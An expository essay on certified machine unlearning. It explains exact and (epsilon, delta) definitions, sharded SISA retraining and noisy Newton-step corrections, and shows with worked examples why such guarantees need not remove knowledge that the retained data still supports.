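# What certified unlearning promises when it matches a retrained model

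## Data deletion and the retrained model used for comparison

Machine unlearning removes the effect of chosen training examples from a model that has already learned from them. The need usually arises from a deletion request, in which a person asks a company to stop using their data after the company has trained a model on it. Certified unlearning adds a mathematical proof about how the model after deletion compares with a retrained model, which is the model the same training procedure would have produced from scratch on the retained data (all the training data except the examples in the request). The proof shows that the two models are so alike, in a precise statistical sense, that an observer could learn little or nothing from the difference.

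The comparison model is retrained without the deleted examples. It may still learn much the same things from the rest of the data, so the guarantee is easy to misread.

### How examples become parameters

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights in a neural network. Training sets those numbers. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual routine for neural networks. Every weight starts at a random value. The program draws an example from the training data, such as a photograph labeled "cat", runs it through the network and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the network's prediction is from the label. It then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the loss, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this with other examples, usually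 in small batches and over several passes through the data.

After training, the network no longer needs the photographs, because its predictions depend on the weights alone. If the company now deletes the cat photograph from its storage, the weights do not change, and whatever small displacement the photograph caused remains. An engineer cannot simply find that displacement and reverse it, because each update started from the weights left by earlier updates, so everything that training computed after the photograph implicitly depends on it. Unlike a row in a database, a training example has no location in the network. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, treat this as the first thing that policymakers get wrong about deletion.

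With some simpler methods, though not with neural networks, deleting an entry from the training data also deletes it from the model. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, keeps its training examples and looks up the closest ones whenever it makes a prediction.

### Where the problem came from

*Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) gave the problem its name. Cao and Yang argued for unlearning partly on privacy grounds. They cited an attack on LibraryThing, a book-cataloguing site, in which researchers used changes in the site's recommendations to infer six purchases per user, with 90% accuracy, for over a million users. They also cited a model for dosing the drug warfarin, from which an attacker who knew some demographic facts about a patient could infer the patient's genetic markers with accuracy as high as 75%. Their other reasons included security,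 since attackers can plant misleading examples in a malware detector's training data, and the detector's owner will want to remove them. They also described a member of their laboratory who lent his laptop to a friend. The friend searched for a television quiz show, and news about the show kept arriving on the owner's phone even after he deleted the search from his history.

They rewrote learning algorithms so that the model depends on the data only through a few sums. A simple spam or malware classifier, for instance, may need only counts, such as how many malicious programs and how many harmless ones contained a given feature. To forget an example, the system subtracts its contribution from the counts and recomputes the model. On a reimplementation of Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, this took less than a second, while retraining took more than a day.

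Cao and Yang also needed a way to tell whether the forgetting had worked. They measured "completeness" as the share of test inputs on which the unlearned system and a retrained system give the same prediction, whether or not it is correct. This measure does not test whether the unlearned system retains information about the deleted material. Later work has continued to use a retrained system for comparison.

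In 2014, the European Union's highest court ruled that people could have a search engine remove certain links about them, and Cao and Yang report that Google had removed 171,183 links by that October. The European Union then put the right into legislation with *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR, which began to apply in May 2018. Article 17 entitles people to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" on any of several grounds, including that they have withdrawn consent, that the organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose, or that it processed the data unlawfully. Exceptions include freedom of expression, legal obligations and some scientific research.

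Article 17 of the GDPR does not mention trained models. Machine learning researchers often assume that it covers such models, but Bogen and colleagues consider this still very much up for debate. They think it would probably be an extreme reading to make a company destroy a whole model, trained on thousands of people's data, because one of them asked. Much of the technical work starts from the hope that the company can keep the model and remove only that person's contribution.

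Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) open *Making AI Forget You* with a deletion request. UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and medical records from half a million participants, had written to one of them to say that some participants had withdrawn and that researchers should no longer use their data. Thousands of models had already learned from those records. The paper defines deletion for learning algorithms that involve chance, then applies the definition to k-means clustering, which sorts data points into k groups, each around a centre that is the average of its points.

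Each centre is an average, so removing one point from a large group moves it only slightly. If the algorithm rounds its centres to a grid as it runs, the rounded centre will usually be the same with or without the point. The algorithm saves enough of its intermediate working to check this when a deletion request arrives. If no rounded centre would have been different, it corrects its saved records and leaves the centres alone. If one would have been, or if the deleted point was one of the randomly chosen starting centres, it retrains from scratch. Ginart and colleagues designed this algorithm and another that divides up the data. Across six datasets, the two handled deletions on average over 100 times faster than rerunning the standard method, and their clusters were of similar quality.

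So under the definition given below, the correct response to a deletion request was, in most cases, to leave the published centres unchanged.

### Comparing distributions of models

D is the training data, and F is the forget set, the examples covered by the deletion request. The retained data is D \ F, meaning D with F removed. The training procedure A produces the original model A(D) and the retrained model A(D \ F). The unlearning procedure U starts from the original model, with access to F and D, and produces U(A(D), F, D).

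For most modern models, two runs of A on identical data will end with different weights. The starting weights and the choice of examples in each batch are random, and when many processors share the work, the order in which they finish can also affect the result. It therefore makes no sense to require that U produce exactly the same weights as retraining. As Bourtoule and colleagues point out, a difference between two models' weights is also no evidence that they learned from different data.

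What A does fix is a probability distribution: some models are likely to come out of it and others are not. Exact unlearning is unlearning whose output has the same distribution as the retrained model. In symbols, for every D, every F contained in D, and every set R of possible models,

Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ R] = Pr[A(D \ F) ∈ R].

Ginart and colleagues stated this condition for deleting a single point, and Bourtoule and colleagues adopted a similar one for deleting a user's whole contribution.

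Cao and Yang knew that training was random, and they counted unlearning as complete if its result was consistent with some model that retraining could have produced. This standard is weaker than matching whole distributions, and it can leave evidence of the deleted data. Suppose that retraining without F yields either of two clusterings, X and Y, each half the time. Suppose also that training with F pushes the algorithm towards X, and that the unlearning procedure, which starts from where the old model stopped, always ends at X. Every output is then a model that retraining could have produced, but F has still influenced the result. An observer who sees X has some evidence that the company trained on F and unlearned it, because X is twice as likely in that case as it would be if the company had never had F. Requiring the unlearned and retrained models to have the same distribution rules this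 out.

Definitions also differ in what counts as "the model". Ginart and colleagues include any data the algorithm stores for later deletions, so a copy of the deleted record in a side file would break the equality even if it never affected a prediction. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) defines exactness by predictions instead, requiring the unlearned and retrained models' outputs to have the same distribution for each input. This condition is weaker because two networks with different weights can give the same outputs, and someone who has the weights can inspect them.

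Throwing the old model away and running A on D \ F always meets the definition. Deletion is therefore always possible, but training a large model may take weeks and cost millions of dollars, which is why Ginart and colleagues call deletion a computational challenge. Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the work by splitting the data among several separately trained models, so that only part of the system has to be retrained after a request.

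### Deletion from a mean

One consequence of the definition is easiest to see in a model with one parameter. Let D be the five numbers 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11, and let A compute their mean, so the "model" is 50/5 = 10. Nothing here is random, so each distribution puts all its probability on a single value.

Now a person who contributed one of the 10s asks for its deletion. Retraining gives the mean of 9, 10, 10 and 11, which is 40/4 = 10. An unlearning procedure in the style of Cao and Yang, which stores the sum and the count, subtracts 10 from the sum of 50 and 1 from the count of 5, and also gets 40/4 = 10. The two results agree, so the deletion is exact, although the model is the same as it was before the deletion.

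Nothing has gone wrong. The influence of a training example is the difference that training on it made, compared with training without it, and for this example the difference was zero. Had the request named the 11, the mean would have fallen to 39/4 = 9.75, so the influence of the 11 was 0.25. (That is also why "do nothing" is not an exact unlearning procedure, although it happens to give the right mean for the first request. The equality has to hold for every forget set.)

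If a model reports the mean of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11, deleting the 10s will not stop it from reporting 10. Even with all three deleted, the retrained model reports the mean of 9 and 11, which is still 10.

### Three claims about a model after deletion

When a company announces that its model has unlearned something, a listener could take the announcement in at least three ways:

1. The model carries no influence of F.
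2. The model cannot answer questions about the subject of F.
3. Nobody can bring the model to answer those questions, whether by rewording them or by training the model a little further.

A model retrained without a work can still reproduce information about it. If a novelist asks a developer to delete her latest book from a language model's training data, and the developer retrains the model without it, the book's text has no influence on the new model. But the retained data still includes reviews, plot summaries and readers' discussions, so the new model may do well on a quiz about the plot. Bogen and colleagues make the same point about Spiderman, noting that a model might still produce pictures that resemble him even if the developer removed every in-copyright image of him from the training data.

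The developer could instead use output suppression, which trains the model to decline every question about the book but leaves the book's influence in place. The model then seems to have lost what it learned about the book, but its weights may still hold information from the text, and a cleverer question may extract it. Even if no question could get the model to discuss the book, the model might have learned some of the novelist's turns of phrase, which would also be influence of F.

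Exact and certified unlearning are about removing the forget set's influence on the model. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) explain in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that the formal definition targets only the additional knowledge the model has because it trained on the forget set. If the retrained model would get an example right, the unlearned model should get it right too. Whether either model can answer questions about the forget set's subject therefore depends on the retained data, which the guarantee does not cover.

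### Differential privacy

The formal language of certified unlearning comes from differential privacy, a standard that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2006 for protecting individual records in a database. It requires a randomised procedure to produce similar distributions of outputs on two datasets that differ in one record, so that anyone who sees the output learns little about whether the record was there. In machine learning the output is the trained model, and the number epsilon limits how much any one training example can shift the odds of getting a particular model. Bourtoule and colleagues stress that this limit cannot be zero in a useful model. If no single record could affect the distribution, one could replace all the records one by one without changing it, so the procedure would have learned nothing. Certified unlearning applies the same idea of closeness to the unlearned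 model and the retrained one. Retraining achieves a gap of zero while still learning all it can from the retained data. Certified unlearning allows a small gap, with a proof that it stays within a stated epsilon and a small additive allowance, delta. Triantafillou and colleagues note that a differentially private training procedure already meets this looser standard when the request names a single record, so the company can leave the model as it is, but the guarantee weakens for larger forget sets. A procedure can also support deletion, even exact deletion, without being private. Ginart and colleagues observe that even an algorithm that publishes its entire dataset can support exact deletion, because it can publish the dataset again without the deleted record.

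## What the epsilon-delta guarantee bounds

Certified unlearning limits the gap between the unlearned and retrained models' distributions with two numbers, epsilon (ε) and delta (δ). Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, wrote the limit as a pair of inequalities. An unlearning procedure U is (ε, δ)-certified for a training procedure A if, for every dataset D, every forget set F that the certificate covers and every set R of possible models,

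Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D \ F) ∈ R] + δ, and

Pr[A(D \ F) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ R] + δ.

Guo and colleagues stated this definition for a forget set of one example. Leaving δ aside, unlearning can make an outcome at most e^ε times as likely as retraining would. That limit is 10.5% likelier at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at ε = 10. When ε and δ are both zero, the definition is that of exact unlearning. The definition needs both inequalities, because at ε = 1 the upper one alone would let U avoid a group of models that retraining produces 63% of the time.

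Delta is an absolute amount, so it matters most for outcomes that are very unlikely after retraining. If retraining could never produce a model, U may still produce it with probability up to δ. Guo and colleagues describe delta as, conceptually, an upper limit on the probability that the bound on the ratio fails. Delta does not limit how bad that failure is. For example, a procedure that retrains from scratch, but in one run out of 10,000 outputs a file containing the forget set, meets the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.0001.

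### Telling the two models apart

Suppose someone receives a model and wants to know whether the company trained on F and then unlearned it, or never trained on F. She may know D, F, A and U, and have unlimited computing power. She lacks only the outcomes of the random choices in training and unlearning.

She picks a rule for deciding, and R is the set of models that lead her to answer "unlearned". Her true positive rate is the chance that she gives this answer about an unlearned model, and her false positive rate is the chance that she gives it about a retrained one. The upper inequality becomes

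true positives ≤ e^ε × false positives + δ.

Guo and colleagues set δ = 0.0001 in their experiments and ε = 1 in several of them. With those values, an observer who mistakes 1% of retrained models for unlearned ones can correctly identify at most 2.718 × 1% + 0.01% = 2.73% of unlearned models. At ε = 0.1, the limit is 1.12%. At ε = 10, the formula gives far more than 100%, so it sets no limit.

The lower inequality gives the tighter limit for an observer who tolerates more false alarms. If she mistakes half of all retrained models for unlearned ones, the upper inequality at ε = 1 limits her true positive rate only to 136%, which is no limit at all. The lower inequality, applied to the models she calls "retrained", limits it to 81.6%. If a coin toss decides which kind of model she gets, the two inequalities together limit her accuracy to about 73% at ε = 1 and 52.5% at ε = 0.1.

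Statisticians call this problem a hypothesis test. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) defines a certificate as a lower bound on a curve that relates the observer's two kinds of error. For each false positive rate, the curve gives the smallest share of unlearned models that any rule would miss. The ε and δ of Guo and colleagues give one such bound. Another is the curve for telling apart two bell curves of equal width whose centres are μ standard deviations apart. At μ = 1, an observer who is wrong about 1% of retrained models can catch at most about 9% of unlearned ones. Pandey and colleagues prefer this version for models with about as many parameters as training examples, because a certificate in ε alone requires disproportionately large noise there. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) applies it to a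 series of deletions and releases.

*Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2023) shows that even retraining may not keep a deleted record private over a series of deletions if people choose what to delete after seeing the published models.

### From distinguishing models to testing their knowledge

So far R has been the set of models that look unlearned to an observer, but the inequalities hold for any set. R can also be the set of models that pass some test, such as a quiz on the plot of the novel whose author asked for its deletion. The inequalities still hold if the test involves chance, for example because the model samples its answers at random. As Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Unseen Threat*, the guarantee survives any further processing of the model, random or not.

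Let p be the chance that a retrained model passes and q the chance that the unlearned model does. The upper inequality gives

q ≤ e^ε · p + δ.

Apply the same inequality to the models that fail. An unlearned model fails with probability 1 − q and a retrained one with probability 1 − p, so 1 − q ≤ e^ε(1 − p) + δ, which rearranges to

q ≥ 1 − e^ε(1 − p) − δ.

The lower inequality, with the roles of the two models exchanged, gives two companion bounds:

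q ≥ e^−ε(p − δ), and

q ≤ 1 − e^−ε(1 − p − δ).

All four hold at once, so the tightest one on each side decides. With δ = 0.0001, they confine q to these ranges:

| Chance p that a retrained model passes | Range of q at ε = 0.1 | Range of q at ε = 1 | Range of q at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.889 to 0.910 | 0.728 to 0.963 | 0.000 to 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.452 to 0.548 | 0.184 to 0.816 | 0.000 to 1.000 |
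| 0.01 | 0.009 to 0.011 | 0.004 to 0.027 | 0.000 to 1.000 |

Suppose the reviews and summaries in the retained data are enough for nine in ten retrained models to pass the quiz. A certificate with ε = 1 then implies that the unlearned model passes at least 72.8% of the time. Tightening the certificate to ε = 0.1 raises that minimum to 88.9%, so the stricter deletion guarantee also gives more assurance that the model retains information about the plot.

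The same bound applies when retrained models lack the knowledge being tested. If the test is to complete a sentence that appears only in the deleted book, and retrained models succeed 1% of the time by luck, the unlearned model can succeed at most 2.7% of the time at ε = 1. The certificate limits how far the unlearned model can differ from a retrained one, whether or not the retrained model knows the subject. Only experiments can establish the retrained models' success rate, p, for a given subject.

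At ε = 10, the certificate rules out almost nothing. For example, if retrained models pass a test in one run out of 20,000, the certificate still allows unlearned models to pass it in nine runs out of ten.

The bounds also hold for average scores. If p and q are the average shares of quiz questions that retrained and unlearned models get right, the derivation is the same, with a randomly picked question as the test. Dolgova and Stich (2026) use the same kind of argument for a model's overall performance in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, with R as the set of models whose performance falls below some threshold.

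Suppressing outputs can therefore invalidate a certificate. If the developer responds to the novelist by training the model to refuse every question about her book, q falls to zero. With p = 0.9, that violates the companion bound q ≥ e^−ε(p − δ) at every ε. A retrained model would probably have answered, so refusing even one question about the book is evidence that somebody asked for a deletion.

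These statements all concern frequencies over many runs of training and unlearning, but the company releases a single model. If p is 0.5, half of all retrained models pass and half fail, so the released model can pass where one particular retrained model fails without violating any bound. Hsu and colleagues looked for such disagreements by searching for slightly altered versions of the photographs in a forget set that the unlearned model still recognised and the retrained model did not. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, they found them for over 7% of the deleted photographs, using changes of about 0.03 in their chosen measure. They treat this as a privacy risk that certificates miss. It may be one, but two models retrained on identical data can also disagree about an altered photograph. To show that a certificate fails, they would have to show that, over many runs, unlearned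 models recognise altered photographs more often than ε and δ allow.

### Meeting the definition without changing the model

The inequalities also show why a differentially private model needs no change when a request names a single example. If A is ε-differentially private, removing one example x from D changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε:

Pr[A(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D \ {x}) ∈ R],

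and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. Now let U return the model that it was given. Its output is A(D), so these are already the two inequalities of the certificate, with δ = 0. Guo and colleagues note that the removal step can therefore be the identity function, the function that returns its input.

The permitted ratio compounds as the forget set grows. Removing two examples takes two steps, from D to D without the first example and then to D without either. Each step multiplies the permitted ratio by e^ε, so after m examples the ratio can reach e^(mε). If a developer trains a model with ε = 0.1, the certificate is 0.1 for one deletion, 1 for ten, and 10 for a hundred, at which point it guarantees almost nothing. Any δ also grows, faster than in proportion to m. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026) observe in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*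 that the developer can keep a total of ε for m deletions by training with ε/m per example.

A smaller ε requires more noise in training, which reduces accuracy. Guo and colleagues measured this effect on the task of naming digits in photographs of house numbers. A private network trained to support ten deletions without being changed got 22.7% of the digits right at a total ε of about 0.1. They also tried a mixed design, in which a private network turns each photograph into a list of features, and a simple classifier that uses those features handles deletions with a calculated correction. That design got 71.2% right at about the same ε.

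*Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) proved that a gap of this kind exists in theory. A private procedure has to hide every possible forget set before anyone makes a request, whereas an unlearning procedure can use the list of examples to remove. Sekhari and colleagues asked how many examples can be deleted while expected error on fresh data stays within 0.01 of the best possible. For convex losses, where training cannot get stuck in a false minimum, procedures that ignore the content of the request can handle about n/√d deletions, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of parameters. Their own procedure can handle about n/d^(1/4). With a million examples and 10,000 parameters, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, their procedure can handle 100,000 deletions, compared with 10,000 for procedures that ignore the request's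 content.

### Why similar weights are not enough

Guo and colleagues used an example to reject a simpler definition, which would require only that the unlearned model's weights be close to the retrained model's. The dataset has d examples. The input of example i is a list of d numbers, all zero except for a 1 in position i, and the target is i. A linear model for this task has one weight per position. If training starts with every weight at zero, or penalises large weights, weight i ends up nonzero when example i was in the training data and exactly zero when it was not.

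Suppose the company deletes example 7, and its unlearning procedure reduces weight 7 to 0.001, while retraining would leave it at 0. The two models are 0.001 apart and make almost the same predictions, but anyone who can read the weights can tell that example 7 was in the training data. The rule "answer 'unlearned' if weight 7 is not zero" has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0%, so the procedure fails the definition for every δ below 1, however large ε is.

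Random noise can hide the remainder. Suppose that unlearning and retraining both add noise to weight 7, and that the noise comes from a Laplace distribution (a symmetric peak with exponentially falling sides) of scale 0.01. Shifting that distribution by 0.001 changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^(0.001/0.01) = e^0.1. If the other weights match those of the retrained model, the same imperfect correction now satisfies the definition with ε = 0.1. A remainder ten times larger would need ten times the noise for the same ε. Guo and colleagues' own method, the Newton step, also makes a correction and relies on a proof that the noise is large enough to hide what the correction missed.

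### What the unlearned model is compared with

In this example, the retrained model needed noise too. If only the unlearned model had it, an observer could identify that model by its nonzero weight. Under Guo and colleagues' definition, a developer who relies on noise therefore has to train with it from the start, which makes the model less accurate even if nobody requests a deletion.

Sekhari and colleagues avoid this cost with a different comparison. They still train a model on the retained data alone, but then run the unlearning procedure on it with an empty request, written ∅. The two distributions that must be close are those of

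U(A(D), F, D) and U(A(D \ F), ∅, D \ F).

Their U has access to stored statistics about the data instead of the data itself. U can now add noise in both cases, and the company can release a noise-free model until the first request arrives.

This definition admits some useless procedures. If U ignores its inputs and always returns a model whose weights are all zero, the two distributions are identical, so U is certified with ε = 0 and δ = 0. The same U would fail Guo and colleagues' definition unless ordinary training also produced all zeros. Sekhari and colleagues address accuracy with a separate limit on the error on fresh data. Dolgova and Stich, who use the same comparison, state that the guarantee does not certify high utility.

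What the guarantee implies about retained knowledge also depends on the model used for comparison. In the table, p was the chance that an ordinary retrained model passes the test. Under Sekhari and colleagues' definition, p is the chance that a retrained model passes after U has processed it. If U returns all zeros, p and q are both zero for any quiz that a blank model fails, even if an ordinary retrained model would pass nine times in ten. So this kind of certificate guarantees that knowledge is retained only to the extent that U preserves it when there is nothing to delete.

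The guarantee still rules out a refusal that the developer adds in response to the request, at least when the retrained model would have answered. An empty request doesn't identify the novel that the model should decline to discuss, so U couldn't add the same refusal to the retrained model, and the two distributions would differ.

Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, gives a still more permissive definition. U is certified if some algorithm, of any kind, sees only the retained data and produces outputs close to those of U. The idea is that a model someone could have made without F cannot reveal much about F. The algorithm could be plain retraining, Sekhari and colleagues' comparison, or a program that prints zeros.

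Gunn then asks what happens if U is certified for every training procedure at once. For any training procedure A and any data point x outside the dataset, we can define a procedure B that returns a blank model if x is in its training data and otherwise does what A does. Since U is certified for every procedure, it is certified for B. Suppose the company trains with B and deletes F from a dataset without x, so that U starts from a properly trained model. If it instead deletes F and x from a dataset containing both, U starts from a blank model. The retained data is the same in both cases, so both outputs must be close to those of the same comparison algorithm, and therefore close to each other. U does about as well from a blank model as from a trained one, so it gains nothing from the original training.

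Gunn calls such procedures "re-training in disguise" and warns against relying on certified unlearning for privacy without also analysing whether the resulting model is correct. Dolgova and Stich make a related argument about speed. If a method takes a fixed number of steps and its certificate covers every possible starting point, it cannot both guarantee good performance and finish sooner than retraining, because otherwise running it from random weights would be a faster way to retrain. They conclude that a certificate should cover the starting points that training on D and on D \ F would produce, and that the definition of unlearning does not require it to cover every possible starting point.

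A large epsilon allows the opposite failure, an accurate model that still depends on the deleted data. Regehr and colleagues study how accurate an unlearned model can be when the loss is strongly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. They also compare U's output with its output on an empty request. On an empty request, their procedure usually returns a model close to the best fit for the data it has. Occasionally it draws a model from a wider region, large enough to contain the best fit for any dataset that a permitted deletion could have reduced to the current one. When a real request arrives and epsilon is large enough, the procedure usually returns a model close to the best fit for the full data, including the examples it was supposed to delete. An observer cannot rule out that this model is one of the occasional draws, and the odds stay within a factor of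 e^ε.

Regehr and colleagues present this as a gain in accuracy. Retraining without m of the n examples adds an error of order (m/n)², and their procedure multiplies that term by e^(−2ε/(d+2)), where d is again the number of parameters. The factor is close to 1 until ε is comparable with d, and they prove that up to about that point no certified procedure can do substantially better than retraining. Beyond it, a procedure can have a valid certificate and still usually return nearly the same model that the company had before the deletion request.

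## How sharded retraining and noisy updates meet the guarantee

A developer who plans for deletion can avoid most of the computation of retraining from scratch by confining each example's influence to a small part of the system and retraining only that part, which gives exact unlearning. She can also correct the finished model approximately and add random noise to hide the remaining error. This gives a certificate with an epsilon above zero, but in neural networks the noise can destroy most of the model's accuracy.

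### Retraining one shard

Bourtoule and colleagues call their method SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The steps are:

1. Divide the training data at random into shards that do not overlap, so that each example is in exactly one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, without sharing weights or updates between models.
3. Within each shard, divide the data again into slices. Train on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on until the training covers the whole shard. Save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's current weights, before adding each new slice.
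4. To make a prediction, let every model vote for a label and return the label with the most votes.
5. When a deletion request arrives, find the example's shard and slice, go back to the last checkpoint from before that slice, and repeat the training from there without the example.

Suppose there are 20 shards with 50 slices each, and the example is in slice 30 of shard 7. The developer keeps the other 19 models. She resumes training shard 7's model from the checkpoint it reached after slice 29. She must also delete the old checkpoints from slice 30 onwards, because the example influenced all of them.

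The result is exact unlearning, with ε and δ both zero. The 19 other models and the shard 7 checkpoint after slice 29 never used the example, so they have the same distribution as they would have had without it. Training on shard 7 then continues from that checkpoint as ordinary training on the retained data, with fresh random choices. The whole collection therefore has the same distribution as one trained from scratch on the retained data, with every remaining example in the same shard and slice as before.

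This argument assumes that the deleted example did not affect which shards the other examples were assigned to, and that the deletion request did not depend on how training turned out. If people request deletion only when the models recognise their photographs, the models the developer keeps are no longer typical of what retraining would produce.

The voting must not depend on the training data either. Bourtoule and colleagues considered training another model to weight the votes, but a later deletion request could also cover that model's training data, and the gain in accuracy was modest.

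The "retrained model" in this guarantee is an ensemble, a group of models that vote, with the same sharding as the original. It is not one large model trained on all the retained data, which might be more accurate and might have learned facts that most of the small models did not. In the bounds on quiz performance, p is now the chance that a retrained ensemble passes.

With 20 shards, a single deletion takes about a twentieth as much computation as full retraining. Slices help less, because most deletions still require repeating the last stages of training, which use the most data. Slices reduce the average computation per deletion by a factor of at most 1.5, if training takes the same total time with and without them. They also require the developer to store about 1,000 checkpoints.

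The savings also shrink as requests accumulate. If the developer handles K requests together, the expected share of the data in affected shards is about 1 − (1 − 1/S)^K, where S is the number of shards. In 2019 Bourtoule and colleagues measured the speed-up with 20 shards and 50 slices on customers' purchase records (Purchase), photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They set the number of requests at about 0.003% of each dataset. In the table below, the third column is calculated from the formula and the fourth gives the speed-up they measured.

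| Dataset | Deletion requests | Expected share of data in affected shards | Speed-up over full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 8 | 34% | 4.63× |
| SVHN | 18 | 60% | 2.45× |
| ImageNet | 39 | 86% | 1.36× |

The speed-ups differ mainly because the larger datasets received more requests. With 60 requests, about 95% of the data would be in an affected shard, which fits the reported finding that the gains disappear at about three requests per shard.

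Sharding lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points on Purchase and SVHN. On ImageNet it lowered top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs whose correct label is among the model's five best guesses, by 19.45 points. Each shard had only about 64 photographs per class, too few to train a good classifier. To address this, Bourtoule and colleagues used transfer learning, in which every model starts from the same network, already trained on other data. When they started from an ImageNet network and used ten shards to learn CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, the ensemble came within 1 point of an unsharded model's top-5 accuracy. But retraining a shard can then delete only CIFAR-100 images, because the ImageNet photographs influenced the starting weights of all ten models and retraining from those weights does not remove that influence.

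### A fact that appears in many shards

Suppose the training data contains 40 documents that all state the same fact, and the developer assigns each of them at random to one of 20 shards. If three of these documents are deleted at their authors' request, the developer has to retrain at most three shards.

The chance that a given shard holds none of the 37 remaining documents is 0.95^37, or about 0.15. On average, about 17 of the 20 shards still hold at least one copy of the fact, compared with 17.4 before the deletion.

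If one copy is enough for a model to learn the fact, about 17 of the 20 models learn it and easily outvote the others. Retraining all 20 without the three documents would give the same result on average. So the developer has deleted the documents exactly, but the system still states the fact.

This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that one copy is enough. If a model needs two copies to learn the fact, about 11 shards have enough, which is a bare majority. If it needs three, only five or six do, and the ensemble might well miss the fact. But it would probably have missed it before the deletion too, when six or seven shards had enough copies. A single model trained on all 37 remaining documents would not have this problem, so the sharding would be responsible for the missing knowledge, not the deletion.

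A developer could instead put related examples in the same shard. Mahi, Ferdous and colleagues (2026) did this with the ten classes of CIFAR-10 in *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures*. They divided the classes among two or three shards, keeping each class in a single shard, so that deleting a class means retraining one small network. For text, the developer would first have to find every document that states the fact. And if only three of the 40 authors ask for deletion, the shard will still contain the other 37 authors' documents.

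### Correcting a finished model

Guo and colleagues avoid retraining. Their method applies to linear classifiers trained with a convex loss and a penalty on large weights, so a single set of weights, w\*, minimizes the total loss. At w\*, the gradient, which is the slope of the total loss with respect to each weight, is zero. Deleting an example removes its contribution to the gradient. If that contribution was Δ, the gradient on the retained data is −Δ at w\*, and the weights need to move until it is zero again.

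The Hessian, H, is a table of numbers that describes how the slope changes as the weights move. Guo and colleagues use it to estimate how far to go, in what mathematicians call a Newton step:

w⁻ = w\* + H⁻¹Δ.

For example, the mean of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 is w\* = 10, the number w that minimises half the sum of the squared distances to the data. If the 11 is removed, its contribution to the slope at w\* is 10 − 11 = −1, and H for the four remaining numbers is 4. The step gives 10 − 1/4 = 9.75, which is the mean of the remaining numbers.

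The step is exact for squared distances because H is the same everywhere. In logistic regression, a standard method for classification, H changes as the weights move, so the step lands near the new best answer and leaves a small gradient, u. If every example's feature vector has length at most 1, Guo and colleagues prove that the length of u is at most 1/(λ²(n − 1)), where λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of training examples. With more data, each example matters less, so the step leaves a smaller error.

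A small u can still reveal something about the deleted example, because its direction depends on that example. To hide this information, the developer adds a random term, bᵀw, to the loss when she first trains the model. The vector b is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each entry, and she keeps it secret. Training then stops where the gradient of the ordinary loss is −b instead of zero.

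An observer who knows the retained data can compute this slope from the released weights. For a retrained model she gets −b, and for an unlearned model she gets u − b. Since she doesn't know b, she has to detect a shift of length |u| in a random vector, which is hard if σ is much larger than |u|.

Each further deletion can add to the leftover gradient, so the algorithm computes an upper bound on what each one adds and keeps a running total of these bounds. The total must not exceed σε/c, where c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ)). At δ = 0.0001, c is about 4.4, so this removal budget is about 0.23σ for ε = 1 and 0.023σ for ε = 0.1. If a deletion would push the total over the budget, the developer retrains from scratch with a new b.

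Some deletions use much more of the budget than others. When Guo and colleagues trained a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, removing oddly shaped digits required the largest corrections and removing typical ones the smallest. The computed bounds were also far above the true leftover gradient, so the developer will often retrain earlier than necessary.

More noise allows more removals before retraining but makes the model less accurate from the start. Guo and colleagues measured this trade-off on a million photographs from LSUN, a dataset of scenes in ten categories, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3% in a model that could support over 10,000 removals, or about 1% of the data, before retraining. One removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds to retrain.

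### What counts as the training data

The 124 seconds covered only the last stage of training, which fit a linear classifier to features that a large network had extracted from the photographs. That network had been trained on a billion Instagram images and then on ImageNet, and the Newton step did not change it.

The certificate covered the linear layer alone. If one of the LSUN photographs had also been among the Instagram images, deleting it from the classifier would have left its influence on the feature extractor in place. The certificate would still have been valid, because the retrained model in the comparison uses the same extractor. Guo and colleagues assumed that the extractor's training data was public and that nobody would need to remove it. (Their mixed design for house numbers, which trains the extractor privately, avoids this assumption by adding the extractor's epsilon to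 the classifier's.)

Any certificate for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data, has the same limit. Here D is the fine-tuning data, and "retraining from scratch" means fine-tuning again from the same pre-trained model. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model on a novelist's books and later uses exact unlearning to remove one of them. The pre-trained model may have learned from reviews of the book or from a pirated copy, and the certificate would be the same in either case.

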